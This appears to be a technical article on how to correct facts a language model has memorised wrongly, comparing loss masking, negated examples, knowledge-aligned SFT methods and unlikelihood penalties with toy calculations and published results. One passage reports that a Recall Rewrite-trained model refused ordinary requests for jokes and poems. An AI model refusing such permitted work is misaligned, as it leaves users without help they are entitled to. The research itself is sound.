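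These documents asserted a falsehood for about 500 tokens after a single warning, whereas "not Sydney but Canberra" negates the falsehood immediately and then gives the truth. The results therefore don't measure the leak in the toy example, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a model will discount a false statement because the text labels it false. The warnings helped only with claims that were wildly implausible to the model, and a memorised error is a claim to which the model already assigns a high probability.

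### Exposure bias and recovery from mistakes

A negated sentence such as "The capital of Australia is not Sydney but Canberra" is poor practice against exposure bias. According to the exposure bias argument, a model trained only on correct prefixes learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. Once it has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it tends to continue with more about Sydney, as ordinary text would. The negated sentence provides a different context, because "not" marks Sydney as wrong before the name appears.

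One reply is that models can detect many of their mistakes without such practice. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models only on correct solutions to synthetic school maths problems. The models' usual mistake was to start calculating a quantity before working out the numbers it depended on. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect this mistake from the model's internal state just after it had named the quantity. The classifier was about 99% accurate overall and flagged around 60% of the cases in which the model had gone wrong. Training on correct text had evidently given the models some ability to detect errors.

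Recovery was much harder. When Ye and colleagues used the classifier to send the model back for another attempt, accuracy on one hard set of problems rose only from 78% to 80%. When they instead trained a new model from scratch on solutions that contained errors, each followed by a marker meaning "go back", it reached about 95%. They then tried to teach the same skill to a model already trained on error-free solutions. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen, brought no significant improvement. Full fine-tuning did, but it took as much training as the model had originally received. If these results carry over to facts, a few hundred corrections are unlikely to teach a general habit of recovering from errors.

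*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that larger models may already be better able to correct their own errors than their usual output shows. It compares how well a model corrects an error in its own output with how well it corrects the same error from an outside source. Claude Sonnet 4 had a "blind spot" of 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku one of 52.5%. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error helped models correct themselves, which suggests that they had the ability but weren't using it. These models are now old, and a model that has memorised an error has less ability to draw on, because it may have no competing answer.

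The argument also applies more to SFT than to training in general. Cen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning uses the model's own output, so the model is exposed to its own errors at that stage. Short factual answers can avoid the problem entirely by starting with the fact, because the model has not yet written anything that could contain an error.

### Stating only the true fact

The simplest remedy is to leave Sydney out of the training text. Training on "The capital of Australia is Canberra" makes the right answer more likely at the position where the model goes wrong, which also makes Sydney less likely. Experiments by Slocum and colleagues support this indirectly. Documents that stated a claim directly and agreed with one another changed a model's answers most effectively, and how realistic they looked mattered much less. Those claims were false, but the training method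 doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

A plain statement gives the model no practice with a user who says that Sydney is the capital, and a developer may want the model to address that mistake openly. In that case, word order matters. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney", the model learns Canberra in the plain context, before the false name appears. To show roughly how much the order matters, the table gives the toy model's odds of Sydney against Canberra on the plain question after one step, starting from 2 to 1. It assumes that Sydney has a probability of 0.5 where it is the target, and that the similarity is 0.9 throughout.

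| Training answer | Odds of Sydney against Canberra |
|---|---|
| … is Canberra | 0.55 |
| … is Canberra, not Sydney | 0.85 |
| … is Canberra, not Sydney (no loss on "Sydney") | 0.55 |
| … is not Sydney but Canberra | 2.32 |
| … is not Sydney but Canberra (no loss on "Sydney") | 1.18 |
| … is not Sydney but Canberra (no loss on "not Sydney but") | 1.60 |

Putting the true answer first makes a bigger difference than anything done to the loss on the negated version.

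### Masking the loss on the false words

The rows marked "no loss" use loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss. The model still reads them as context for the tokens that follow, but training doesn't ask it to produce them. Formally, each term gets a weight m_t of 1 or 0:

L = −(1/M) Σ_t m_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1 … y_{t−1}), where M = Σ_t m_t

Setting m_t to 0 for "Sydney" removes the loss term that raises its probability. Masking "not" as well is worse in the toy example, because the term for "not" was lowering the probability of Sydney more than that of Canberra. Masking also can't correct a badly placed answer, since Canberra is still a target only after the words that reveal it.

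Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested whether a model can learn from text without learning to reproduce the masked words. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B, a small open model, on answers about invented authors, and treated the authors' names as the words to suppress. One version masked the names. Another applied an unlikelihood loss to them, which lowers their probability directly. The figures are percentages of test answers:

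| Training | Contains an author's name | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary loss on every word | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5 | 22.3 |

Masking removed most of the names, although the loss did not penalise them. The models learned to write "she" or "he", or to leave out the subject. They also learned many of the facts, but fewer than the model trained on every word. Before training, the model had mostly copied names from the questions, so masking suppressed an existing habit, probably because the remaining words trained it to phrase answers differently. But the model had not already memorised anything about these authors. The experiment shows that masking can keep a model from learning to say something, which is easier than removing an answer it has already memorised.

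Other researchers mask wrong answers as a precaution when they train models to check their own work. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), a training example can contain a wrong first answer, a critique and a revision, but the loss covers only the critique and revision. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) trains the model only on a closing tag that marks the wrong response as unverified.

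The case for masking is stronger for facts than the maths experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest. Even when half the solution steps contained an inserted error, masking raised average accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.7%, while training on error-free solutions gave 91.8%. But the researchers drew the errors at random. If a step has two valid continuations and eight wrong ones, an error rate of one half gives each valid continuation a probability of 0.25 and each wrong one only about 0.06, so a model that picks the likeliest continuation still gets the step right. A factual correction repeats the same wrong answer every time, so at the same error rate Sydney alone would have a probability of 0.5.

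### Putting the false claim in the prompt

A developer can also put the error in the user's question, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?", and train the model to answer "No, the capital is Canberra." SFT usually puts no loss on the prompt, so this has the same effect as masking the false claim, and the text resembles something a user might write. It also trains the model to correct a mistaken user, which a plain statement of the fact doesn't do.

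Excluding prompts from the loss, as is usual, seems to reduce what a model learns from them. Slocum and colleagues taught a model false claims through conversations instead of documents. The model accepted the claims less often when the loss covered only the assistant's messages than when it also covered the user's. But the assistant endorsed the claims in these conversations, so the experiment didn't test masking prompts when the reply rejects the claim.

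A model can also learn a general policy towards claims in its prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept false statements inside a special tag. On simple questions, the original model accepted such statements 9% of the time. After training on 100 facts, the rate was 65% for statements not included in the training, and after 10,000 facts it was 86%. An internal measure of whether the model was treating the tagged statements as false fell to nearly zero.

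That experiment trained models to agree, but a habit of disagreeing, learned from corrections, could spread in the same way. If every training prompt contains a false claim, contradicting the user is always the right response, and the model may start to contradict users who are right. Adding prompts with true claims means that contradicting the user is no longer always right. The training set should also include the question on its own, because "No, the capital is Canberra" trains the right answer only in a context where the user has already mentioned Sydney.

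### Training on the model's own attempts

A more direct way to address exposure bias is to let the model answer and train it on what it should have written instead. The oldest version is scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct tokens in the prefix with the model's own choices while keeping the original targets. Switching between generation and training at every step is too slow for large models, so Cen and colleagues prepare the answers that mix correct and model-chosen tokens in batches between rounds of training.

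When used to correct facts, this method can reinforce the error. Suppose the target answer is "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the model's own choice, "Sydney", replaces the first word. The remaining targets don't change, so training teaches the model to continue "Sydney" with "is the capital of Australia". The loss doesn't raise the probability of "Sydney" itself, but it makes the model more likely to complete the false sentence once it has started it. With the replacement rate of 0.2 that Cen and colleagues used, and a probability of 0.60 for "Sydney", this would happen in 12% of the mixed answers. They recommend a low rate because mixed text can drift from the original meaning.

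Their second method avoids this. The model first writes a complete answer. Then, with the correct answer in its prompt, it goes through what it wrote and predicts the next token at each position. Where the predicted token differs from the original, the predicted token becomes a training target. The loss ignores positions where the two match. In one example, the model had calculated a price of $484,000, and the correction changed a single digit to give $482,000.

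The method's advantage for correcting facts is that it trains the model on its own wording. If the model tends to write "Australia's capital city is Sydney", the target Canberra falls after "Australia's capital city is", where the developer's sentence would never have placed it. The method depends on the model following the correct answer in its prompt. If the memorised error is so strong that the model still predicts Sydney, the two versions agree, the loss skips that position and the error remains. Cen and colleagues report improvements over ordinary SFT in summarisation, general questions and maths, but these tests measure overall quality, not whether particular false beliefs disappear.

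Using real attempts also matters because artificial errors can be too easy to correct. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in diffusion models, which fill in missing words over several passes and can revise words they have already written. One such model, LLaDA2.1, is trained to repair random wrong tokens, but in use it has to repair tokens that it chose itself. Almost any model can detect the error in "The capital of Australia is teapot", but the error in "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is harder to detect for a model that chose "Sydney" itself.

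## Choosing training answers the model can already support

A developer can also use the model's own output to decide what the training answers should say. Training a model on facts it lacks can damage its existing knowledge, so one remedy is to leave those facts out. *Stick to What You Know*, a comparison from August 2026, calls this approach knowledge-aligned SFT. The approach splits each training answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately, and counts the answer as aligned only if every claim is already part of the base model's knowledge. Most versions change only the training text and leave the loss as it is, which makes this approach the main alternative to a penalty.

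### Training on the model's own answers

In *FLAME*, a 2024 forerunner of this approach, Lin, Gao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183. The model generated some of the training biographies on its own and others with retrieved documents in its prompt, which made those much more accurate. The researchers scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports.

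| Llama 2 7B | Claims supported (%) | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with solved examples | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on the retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| Preference training, its own better biographies over its own worse ones | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
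| Preference training, retrieval-based biographies over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate text made the model less accurate. The difference with SFT was only about two points on one small model, which would be weak evidence alone, but with preference training the difference was 18 points. The model taught to prefer the retrieval-based biographies wrote about 48 claims per person, up from 36, but fewer of them were correct than before any training. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had learned to produce the kind of detail that retrieval supplies, without having the documents.

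They built FLAME on this finding and applied it to Llama 2 70B, using 3,200 instructions from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. The model first separates instructions that need factual answers from those that do not, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. FLAME keeps the human answers for the second kind. For each factual instruction, it replaces the human answer with ten that the base model writes after seeing five similar instructions with their answers. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 44.7% with ordinary SFT to 49.5% with FLAME, and the model followed instructions about as well. On two broader sets of factual questions, one score rose by about three points and the other barely changed.

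FLAME's second stage is preference training. The model writes four answers to each instruction and grades how well each one follows it, and the best and worst form a pair. Training on these pairs alone made biographies about a fifth longer and cut the share of supported claims from 44.7% to 42.3%. FLAME therefore adds pairs for the factual instructions, chosen by checking claims against retrieved text. It discards a factual pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. The complete method reached 47.9%, with more correct claims than the ordinary pipeline (25.9 per biography against 24.6) and fewer wrong ones (28.5 against 35.0). The model before fine-tuning, prompted with solved examples, still did better, at 53.1%.

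FLAME treats a model's output as a reflection of its knowledge, so when the model generates false statements, FLAME trains on those too. This probably matters more for small models, which may explain why later researchers could not reproduce the gain. In the 2026 comparison, FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary SFT on a four-billion-parameter model.

### Filtering out unfamiliar claims and examples

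Another approach starts from the human answers and removes content unfamiliar to the model. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, compute the model's uncertainty about each claim from its token probabilities and delete the most uncertain quarter. GPT-4o then joins the remaining claims into a new answer. The 2026 comparison calls this version UNIT_cut. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it made the model's answers more truthful but less helpful.

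Wu and colleagues preferred to keep the original answers and append a section listing the claims the model was unsure of. The trained models could predict their own uncertainty fairly well, but their warnings were only slightly better than chance at picking out false claims. Even at the best possible threshold, the uncertainty score separated true from false claims with only about 62% accuracy. A model can be certain of a false claim, so keeping only low-uncertainty claims offers little protection against memorised errors.

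Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, filter whole examples with a method named NOVA. The base model writes several answers to an instruction, and NOVA takes two measurements:

- How much the answers agree with one another, which it computes from the spread of the model's internal states at the last token of each answer.
- How many of them agree with the training answer. A second model groups answers that imply each other, finds the group that fits the training answer best, and reports the share of all answers in that group.

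Both measurements are necessary. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital gives perfectly consistent answers, so by the first measurement it appears as familiar with the fact as a model that always names Canberra. Only the second measurement shows that its answer differs from the training answer.

NOVA averages each example's rank for familiarity with its rank for quality, which a separate model judges, and keeps the top 5–15%. On Llama 3 8B, training on the top 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 42.4% to 50.3%. Keeping 15% gave 45.9%. On a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, ranking by familiarity alone raised the share further, to 55.6%. But the score for following instructions fell from 64.6 to 48.6, so the most familiar examples evidently didn't teach the model to answer very well.

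### Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite

The 2026 comparison adds two methods that edit answers instead of discarding them. Evidence Rewrite repairs FLAME by checking facts:

1. The base model writes an answer to each factual prompt, then a longer version with more detail.
2. GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims.
3. A search finds five relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-4o mini decides whether they support it.
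4. GPT-4o mini writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too few are left.

Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and uses no outside evidence:

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, which always stay.
2. For each remaining claim it writes five questions that should not give the answer away.
3. The base model answers every question twice.
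4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions drew an answer that implies it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicts it.
6. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims from the human answer, or replaces the answer with a refusal.

The idea resembles SLiCK, but the questions are worded differently, and the test applies to single claims within long answers. For Qwen 3 4B, an open model, 79% of the claims that needed knowledge passed the test. Processing 3,467 Open Assistant examples cost about $44, and 302 of them became refusals.

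The probes make mistakes. In nine answers out of ten, the model correctly gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became a capital, but the questions also covered the city, and the filter removed the claim because three answers named the wrong one. Nearly a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answer. In seven cases, the rewriting model returned a refusal although the filter had removed nothing.

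### Results on Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B

The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked the resulting models for 500 biographies (the Biography test) and for descriptions of 500 varied subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page (WildHalu). The table shows total claims, rounded to the nearest hundred. The counts of false claims were calculated from the published numbers and percentages of supported claims.

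| Training answers | WildHalu: refusals | True claims | False claims | Biography: refusals | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 2 | 8,100 | 2,500 | 4 | 5,100 | 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,900 | 2,900 | 6 | 5,100 | 9,800 |
| UNIT_cut | 0 | 8,100 | 1,900 | 3 | 5,000 | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,800 | 1,900 | 6 | 3,700 | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,200 | 1,200 | 252 | 2,600 | 2,000 |

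Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers, with 84% of claims supported on WildHalu and 56% on Biography, against 77% and 36% for ordinary SFT. But it also removed a lot of accurate detail. On Biography it removed about 7,000 false claims and 2,500 true ones, a trade-off many developers would accept. On WildHalu it removed more true claims (about 1,900) than false ones (about 1,300). UNIT_cut removed fewer false claims but almost no true ones, so it is arguably the better choice where detail matters.

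The headline FActScores make Recall Rewrite look even better because this comparison counts a refusal as fully supported. On Biography the score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but a model that refused every request would score 100. A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people both models described, for whom 49% of the ordinary model's claims were true, against 56% of Recall Rewrite's. So more than half of the rise in the share of true claims, from 36% to 56%, came from declining to describe obscure people, and the rest came from better answers. Most of the refusals were appropriate. For example, Recall Rewrite declined to describe Maja Jager, a Danish archer to whom the ordinary model gave a fictitious career in Swedish pop. But Recall Rewrite also refused to describe the drug Lovenox, about which the ordinary model made 21 claims, all true.

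The number of refusals in the training data also matters. When the researchers limited refusals to 100, the model refused only 66 biographies, and its share of supported claims fell to 44%, about level with UNIT_cut.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the content of the answers matters too. The researchers kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied the share of known claims in the other answers. After training on only known claims, 52% of the model's claims in biographies were true and it refused 214 times. When half the training claims were unknown, these figures fell to 40% and 13 refusals, and when all were unknown, they were 39% and 4. Training on half unknown claims did nearly as much harm as training on only unknown claims, so removing a small share of the unknown claims from a training set may achieve little. The experiment did not control for the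 length of the answers, which ranged from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6 across the three training sets.

OLMo 3 7B, whose training history is public, showed the same pattern, but smaller. Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 78% to 83% on WildHalu, with 40 refusals, and from 37% to 47% on Biography, with 120 refusals. The official OLMo model, which also went through preference training and reinforcement learning, scored 79% on WildHalu and 52% on Biography.

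UnknownBench measures refusals directly by mixing answerable questions with ones that have no answer. The published precision and recall figures imply the following refusal rates for Qwen 3 4B, in per cent:

| Why some questions have no answer | Unanswerable refused: ordinary SFT | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: ordinary SFT | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
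| False premise | 57 | 64 | 12 | 23 |
| Invented concept | 44 | 66 | 12 | 27 |
| Invented word in place of a noun | 51 | 79 | 24 | 47 |

Recall Rewrite became more cautious on all three sets, but on questions with false premises it gained more wrong refusals than right ones. The model also refused some requests that need no facts. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and the like, and these refusals accounted for its entire drop in score. Its average over four general tests, including maths and coding, fell by less than one point.

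### SEAL: a token for rejecting the target

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, leave the training answers alone and change the loss. Their method, SEAL, adds a "reject" token to the vocabulary. Wherever the model's first choice is not the target token, part of the target probability moves to the reject token. The part that moves is

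α = τ × (1 − p(target) / p(most likely token))

with τ = 0.5. It is zero when the target is already the most likely token and approaches one half when the model finds the target very unlikely. The loss is

L = −Σ_t [(1 − α_t) log p(y_t) + α_t log p(reject)] − Σ_t c_t log(1 − p(reject))

where c_t is 1 if the model's first choice is correct and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages the model from rejecting tokens that it could have predicted. When the model later writes an answer, it never outputs the reject token. It compares eight candidate continuations at a time and marks down those in which the reject token was probable.

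Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Average accuracy over four sets of short questions was 35.2% with ordinary SFT, 38.6% with SEAL and 27.6% with FLAME. Much of SEAL's gain over ordinary SFT came from searching through candidates. With greedy decoding it scored 37.1%, about the same as SFT on only the known examples (37.2%). SEAL's advantage over this filtering was clearer in long answers, where one example can mix familiar and unfamiliar claims.

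The reject token's probability also helps indicate which questions the model can answer. It was below 0.1 on 75% of the questions the model could answer, and the token was among the three most likely on 78% of those it got wrong. Huang and colleagues did not separate confident errors from hesitant ones, so these results don't show that the token would flag a memorised error.

### What each method does to a correction

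Suppose a developer applies these methods to the statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.60 and Canberra 0.30.

FLAME replaces the developer's answer with the model's own. Of ten sampled answers, about six would be Sydney and three Canberra, matching the model's existing probabilities, so training on them would on average leave the error unchanged. With a single sample, Sydney would probably become the training answer, and training would make it more likely. Evidence Rewrite would remove Sydney as unsupported, but it could train on Canberra only if the model had written it.

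Recall Rewrite would almost certainly delete the correction. At its sampling temperature of 0.5, each answer has about a one-in-five chance of being Canberra. A question passes only if both its answers are Canberra, which happens about 4% of the time. The claim survives only if at least three of the five questions pass, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. If Sydney and Canberra were the only candidates, the claim would have an even chance of surviving once Canberra's probability at temperature 1 reached about 0.61. The model would already give the right answer under greedy decoding at that point, so the filter mainly keeps corrections that are no longer needed.

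This happens in the researchers' examples. One human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's answers said 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. Recall Rewrite deleted the sentence, so the new answer doesn't train the model to stop saying 27%. Another human answer correctly attributed some lyrics to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, while the model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times. Recall Rewrite replaced that human answer with a refusal, which may train the model not to name the wrong song but can't teach it the right one. The researchers count both cases as successes because they aim to avoid training on claims the model doesn't know. They recommend retrieval or further pretraining for adding facts.

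SEAL weakens the correction but doesn't block it, because the target token always keeps at least half the target probability. With these probabilities α is 0.25, so the target for Canberra is 0.75 instead of 1. The push on Canberra's logit falls from 0.70 to 0.45, while the push against Sydney stays at 0.60. One step still puts Canberra ahead, at about 0.53. For a memorised error, with Sydney at 0.98 and Canberra at 0.01, α is almost one half, and one step raises Canberra to about 0.04 instead of 0.07. SEAL therefore corrects most slowly when the model is most confident in a wrong answer.

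### When to use this approach

Knowledge-aligned training suits general instruction data, which is meant to teach a model how to answer rather than particular facts. An example that teaches the model to explain dark matter briefly works just as well without the 85% figure. But when the data is meant to correct facts, a filter that compares those facts with the model's beliefs will remove the most important ones. It may also remove half-known facts, which Gekhman and colleagues found the most useful to train on.

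Only Evidence Rewrite and FLAME's preference stage check claims against outside evidence. If a volunteer had written that Sydney is Australia's capital, Recall Rewrite would pass the claim because the model gives the same answer. Popular mistakes are the most likely to get through, since the model and the people who write training answers may have picked them up from the same sources.

A developer who wants to replace a memorised error can therefore filter the general instruction answers, but should leave the corrections unfiltered once someone has checked them against a reliable source. For the filter, UNIT_cut takes little compute, while Recall Rewrite suits cases where false claims do enough harm to justify the refusals. Kaplan and colleagues make a similar distinction when protecting old knowledge. They freeze some of the model's parameters when training doesn't need to add facts, and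 use self-distillation when it does.

Recall Rewrite's probes are still useful for corrections if the developer looks for repeated mistakes rather than correct answers. As with SLiCK's samples, ten answers that all make the same mistake suggest that the model has memorised an error. They also show the developer which false name or number to penalise.

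## Penalising a known false answer

If repeated prompting shows that a model's usual wrong answer is Sydney, a developer can train it not to give that answer. Developers usually do this with the unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of a chosen token but doesn't specify what should replace it. Many of the method's failures come from that omission.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the loss to stop models from repeating themselves. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles with ordinary cross-entropy and let it continue passages by greedy decoding. About 44% of the four-word sequences it wrote were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. For a set C of unwanted tokens at one position, the unlikelihood loss is

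L_UL = −Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p_c)

It is zero when the unwanted tokens have no probability and grows without limit as one of them approaches certainty. Welleck and colleagues add it to the cross-entropy loss with a weight α:

L = −log p(target) − α Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p_c)

In one version, the unwanted tokens were the words already used in the passage. In another, the model wrote its own continuation and the loss penalised the phrases it repeated there. Training with both versions cut the duplicates to 5.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

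Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the method from penalising repetition to penalising contradiction. They trained dialogue models with cross-entropy on replies that fit the conversation and with unlikelihood on replies that contradict it.

A penalty can fix repetition more easily than a factual error. If a model is about to write "Portuguese" for the fifth time in a row, almost any other word is an improvement, but only "Canberra" correctly completes "The capital of Australia is".

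### Where Sydney's probability goes

The probabilities at a position sum to one, so 1 − p(Sydney) is the total probability of every other token. The penalty is therefore a cross-entropy loss whose target is "anything except Sydney". With p_S for Sydney's probability, its gradient is

- p_S for Sydney, so that a step of size 1 lowers Sydney's logit by p_S;
- −p_k × p_S / (1 − p_S) for every other token k, so that the step raises its logit in proportion to its current probability.

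In the running example, Sydney's logit falls by 0.60, the same amount as under SFT. The factor p_S / (1 − p_S) is 1.5, so Canberra's logit rises by 0.45 and Melbourne's by 0.09. The table shows the result of one step on this model and on a model that starts with the probabilities of Canberra and Melbourne swapped.

| Token | Canberra second: before | After | Melbourne second: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
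| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Melbourne | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| All else | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probability of Sydney falls by the same amount in both cases. Both models would pass a test that only checked whether they still answered Sydney, even though the second now answers Melbourne. A penalty alone removes one error but may introduce another, so it needs either training on the correct answer as well or a model that already gives that answer substantial probability.

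Adding a positive target doesn't help as quickly as one might expect. These are the probabilities after one update of the model that has Melbourne in second place:

| Training | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on Canberra | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Penalty on Sydney | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Both, with α = 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Cross-entropy on Canberra, step twice as large | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

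The combined loss raises Melbourne's probability even though Canberra is the target. Welleck and colleagues point out that with α = 1, the combined gradient raises every other token when the penalised one has a probability above 0.5. More generally, the threshold is 1/(1 + α), so a heavier penalty has this effect even when the false answer is less probable. A second combined step puts Canberra ahead, at 0.49 to Melbourne's 0.32, but a single SFT step of twice the size is enough to do the same.

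Whatever the probabilities, one unit of cross-entropy on Canberra raises the log of the odds of Canberra against Sydney at least as much as one unit of penalty on Sydney. The cross-entropy raises it by p_S + (1 − p_C), where p_S and p_C are the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra. The penalty raises it by p_S + p_C × p_S / (1 − p_S), which can't be larger because p_C can't exceed 1 − p_S. The two amounts are equal only when Sydney and Canberra are the only possible tokens, and the two losses are then the same function.

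So where the developer knows the right token, stronger SFT can do whatever the penalty does at that position. The penalty is more useful where there is no good target. This can happen even when the truth is known, because the false name may appear in the middle of the model's own text, as in "Parliament sits in Sydney, a short walk from the harbour". Replacing Sydney with Canberra would make the rest of the sentence false. A penalty doesn't require a replacement, only that someone flag the word.

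### Confident false statements

Researchers often suggest penalising errors that a model makes with confidence, partly because the penalty pushes hardest where the model is most confident. These errors are also hard to detect from the model's behaviour, so the developer needs an outside check to find them and then a way to correct them.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, showed how hard it was to detect wrong answers from an old GPT-3 model. They asked it about 2,000 questions, then asked again with the start of the answer already written, either as a doubtful phrase ("I am not sure but it could be") or a certain one ("It must be"). Between 83% and 90% of the correct answers stayed the same, but so did between 33% and 48% of the wrong ones. Among the answers that stayed the same, the change in the model's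 confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong. The amount of variation among repeated answers was a better indicator.

Joo and colleagues end by proposing unlikelihood training for these cases. A developer would collect false statements that the model makes confidently, such as those that name an entity closely related to the right one, and penalise them. They did not test the idea. The Melbourne example suggests a difficulty, because when a model wrongly names a closely related entity, other closely related entities are usually almost as probable and could replace it.

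The penalty is also weaker than it sounds. If Sydney starts at a probability of 0.98 and Canberra at 0.01, one step of the penalty leaves Sydney above 0.9 and raises Canberra to about 0.04, compared with 0.07 for an SFT step. *PretrainRL* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning during pretraining, traces factual hallucination to the low probability that models give to true statements. If that is the main cause, lowering the probability of a false statement treats only part of the problem.

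### A test on negated facts

In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing the penalty on stored facts. They worked with BERT, one of the early models that often ignored negation. They wrote rules that turn a Wikipedia sentence into its negation and gave BERT both versions together, with one word hidden in the negated one. For example, BERT saw "Humans have a rational soul" followed by "Humans do not have a rational ___", and an unlikelihood loss penalised the probability it gave to "soul".

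Half the training examples used sentences without the added negation. Their loss kept BERT's probabilities for the hidden word close to those of the original model, a form of self-distillation that counteracts the penalty. The researchers also trained a control with self-distillation only. They tested all three models on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-gap facts from four sources, and on a negated version of it.

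| Source of the facts | Wrong on negated facts (%): original | Self-distillation only | With penalty | Right on ordinary facts (%): original | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| ConceptNet | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| T-REx | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| Google-RE | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

The average error on negated facts fell from 9% to 4%, and BERT recalled ordinary facts as well as before. On SQuAD and ConceptNet, a control without the penalty produced more than half of the improvement, but on the other two sources all of the improvement came from the penalty.

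The example outputs show which answers gained probability. BERT originally completed "iOS is not developed by" with "Apple", but after training it preferred "Microsoft", previously its third choice. For "Charles Nodier did not die in", its answer changed from "Paris" to "vain". Both new answers are acceptable because nearly anything completes a negated fact correctly. The task therefore allows many answers, as avoiding repetition does, but the same shift towards other candidates would be an error in answer to "Who develops iOS?"

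When the researchers removed the true sentence before the gap, the model did poorly on both ordinary and negated facts, so the penalty seems to have worked because the context already contained the true fact. The gain also faded with later training. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on a small dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty raised its accuracy on items with negation from 65% to 74%, but on two much larger datasets the gains were under two points. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model forget what it had learned about negation. Mixing the penalty into that training did not help.

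### Gradient ascent

A cruder penalty reverses the sign of cross-entropy, so the loss on Sydney is +log p_S and training reduces Sydney's probability. Researchers call this gradient ascent or negative likelihood. One step lowers Sydney's logit by 1 − p_S and raises each other logit by that token's probability. In the running example, Sydney and Canberra both have a probability of 0.44 after this step.

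The difference from unlikelihood is clearer at other starting points:

| Sydney's probability | Fall in its logit under unlikelihood | Fall in its logit under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Gradient ascent pushes weakly against a false answer when the model is confident in it, pushes hardest when the answer's probability is almost zero, and never stops. Cutting Sydney's probability from one in ten thousand to one in a million improves this loss by 4.6, although no user would notice the difference. Raising Canberra's probability from 0.30 to 1 improves the cross-entropy by only 1.2. A model trained on both losses can therefore gain more by making an already unlikely answer even less likely than by learning the right one, and the damage spreads to other text through the shared weights. Under the unlikelihood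 loss, cutting Sydney's probability from 1% to zero gains only 0.01.

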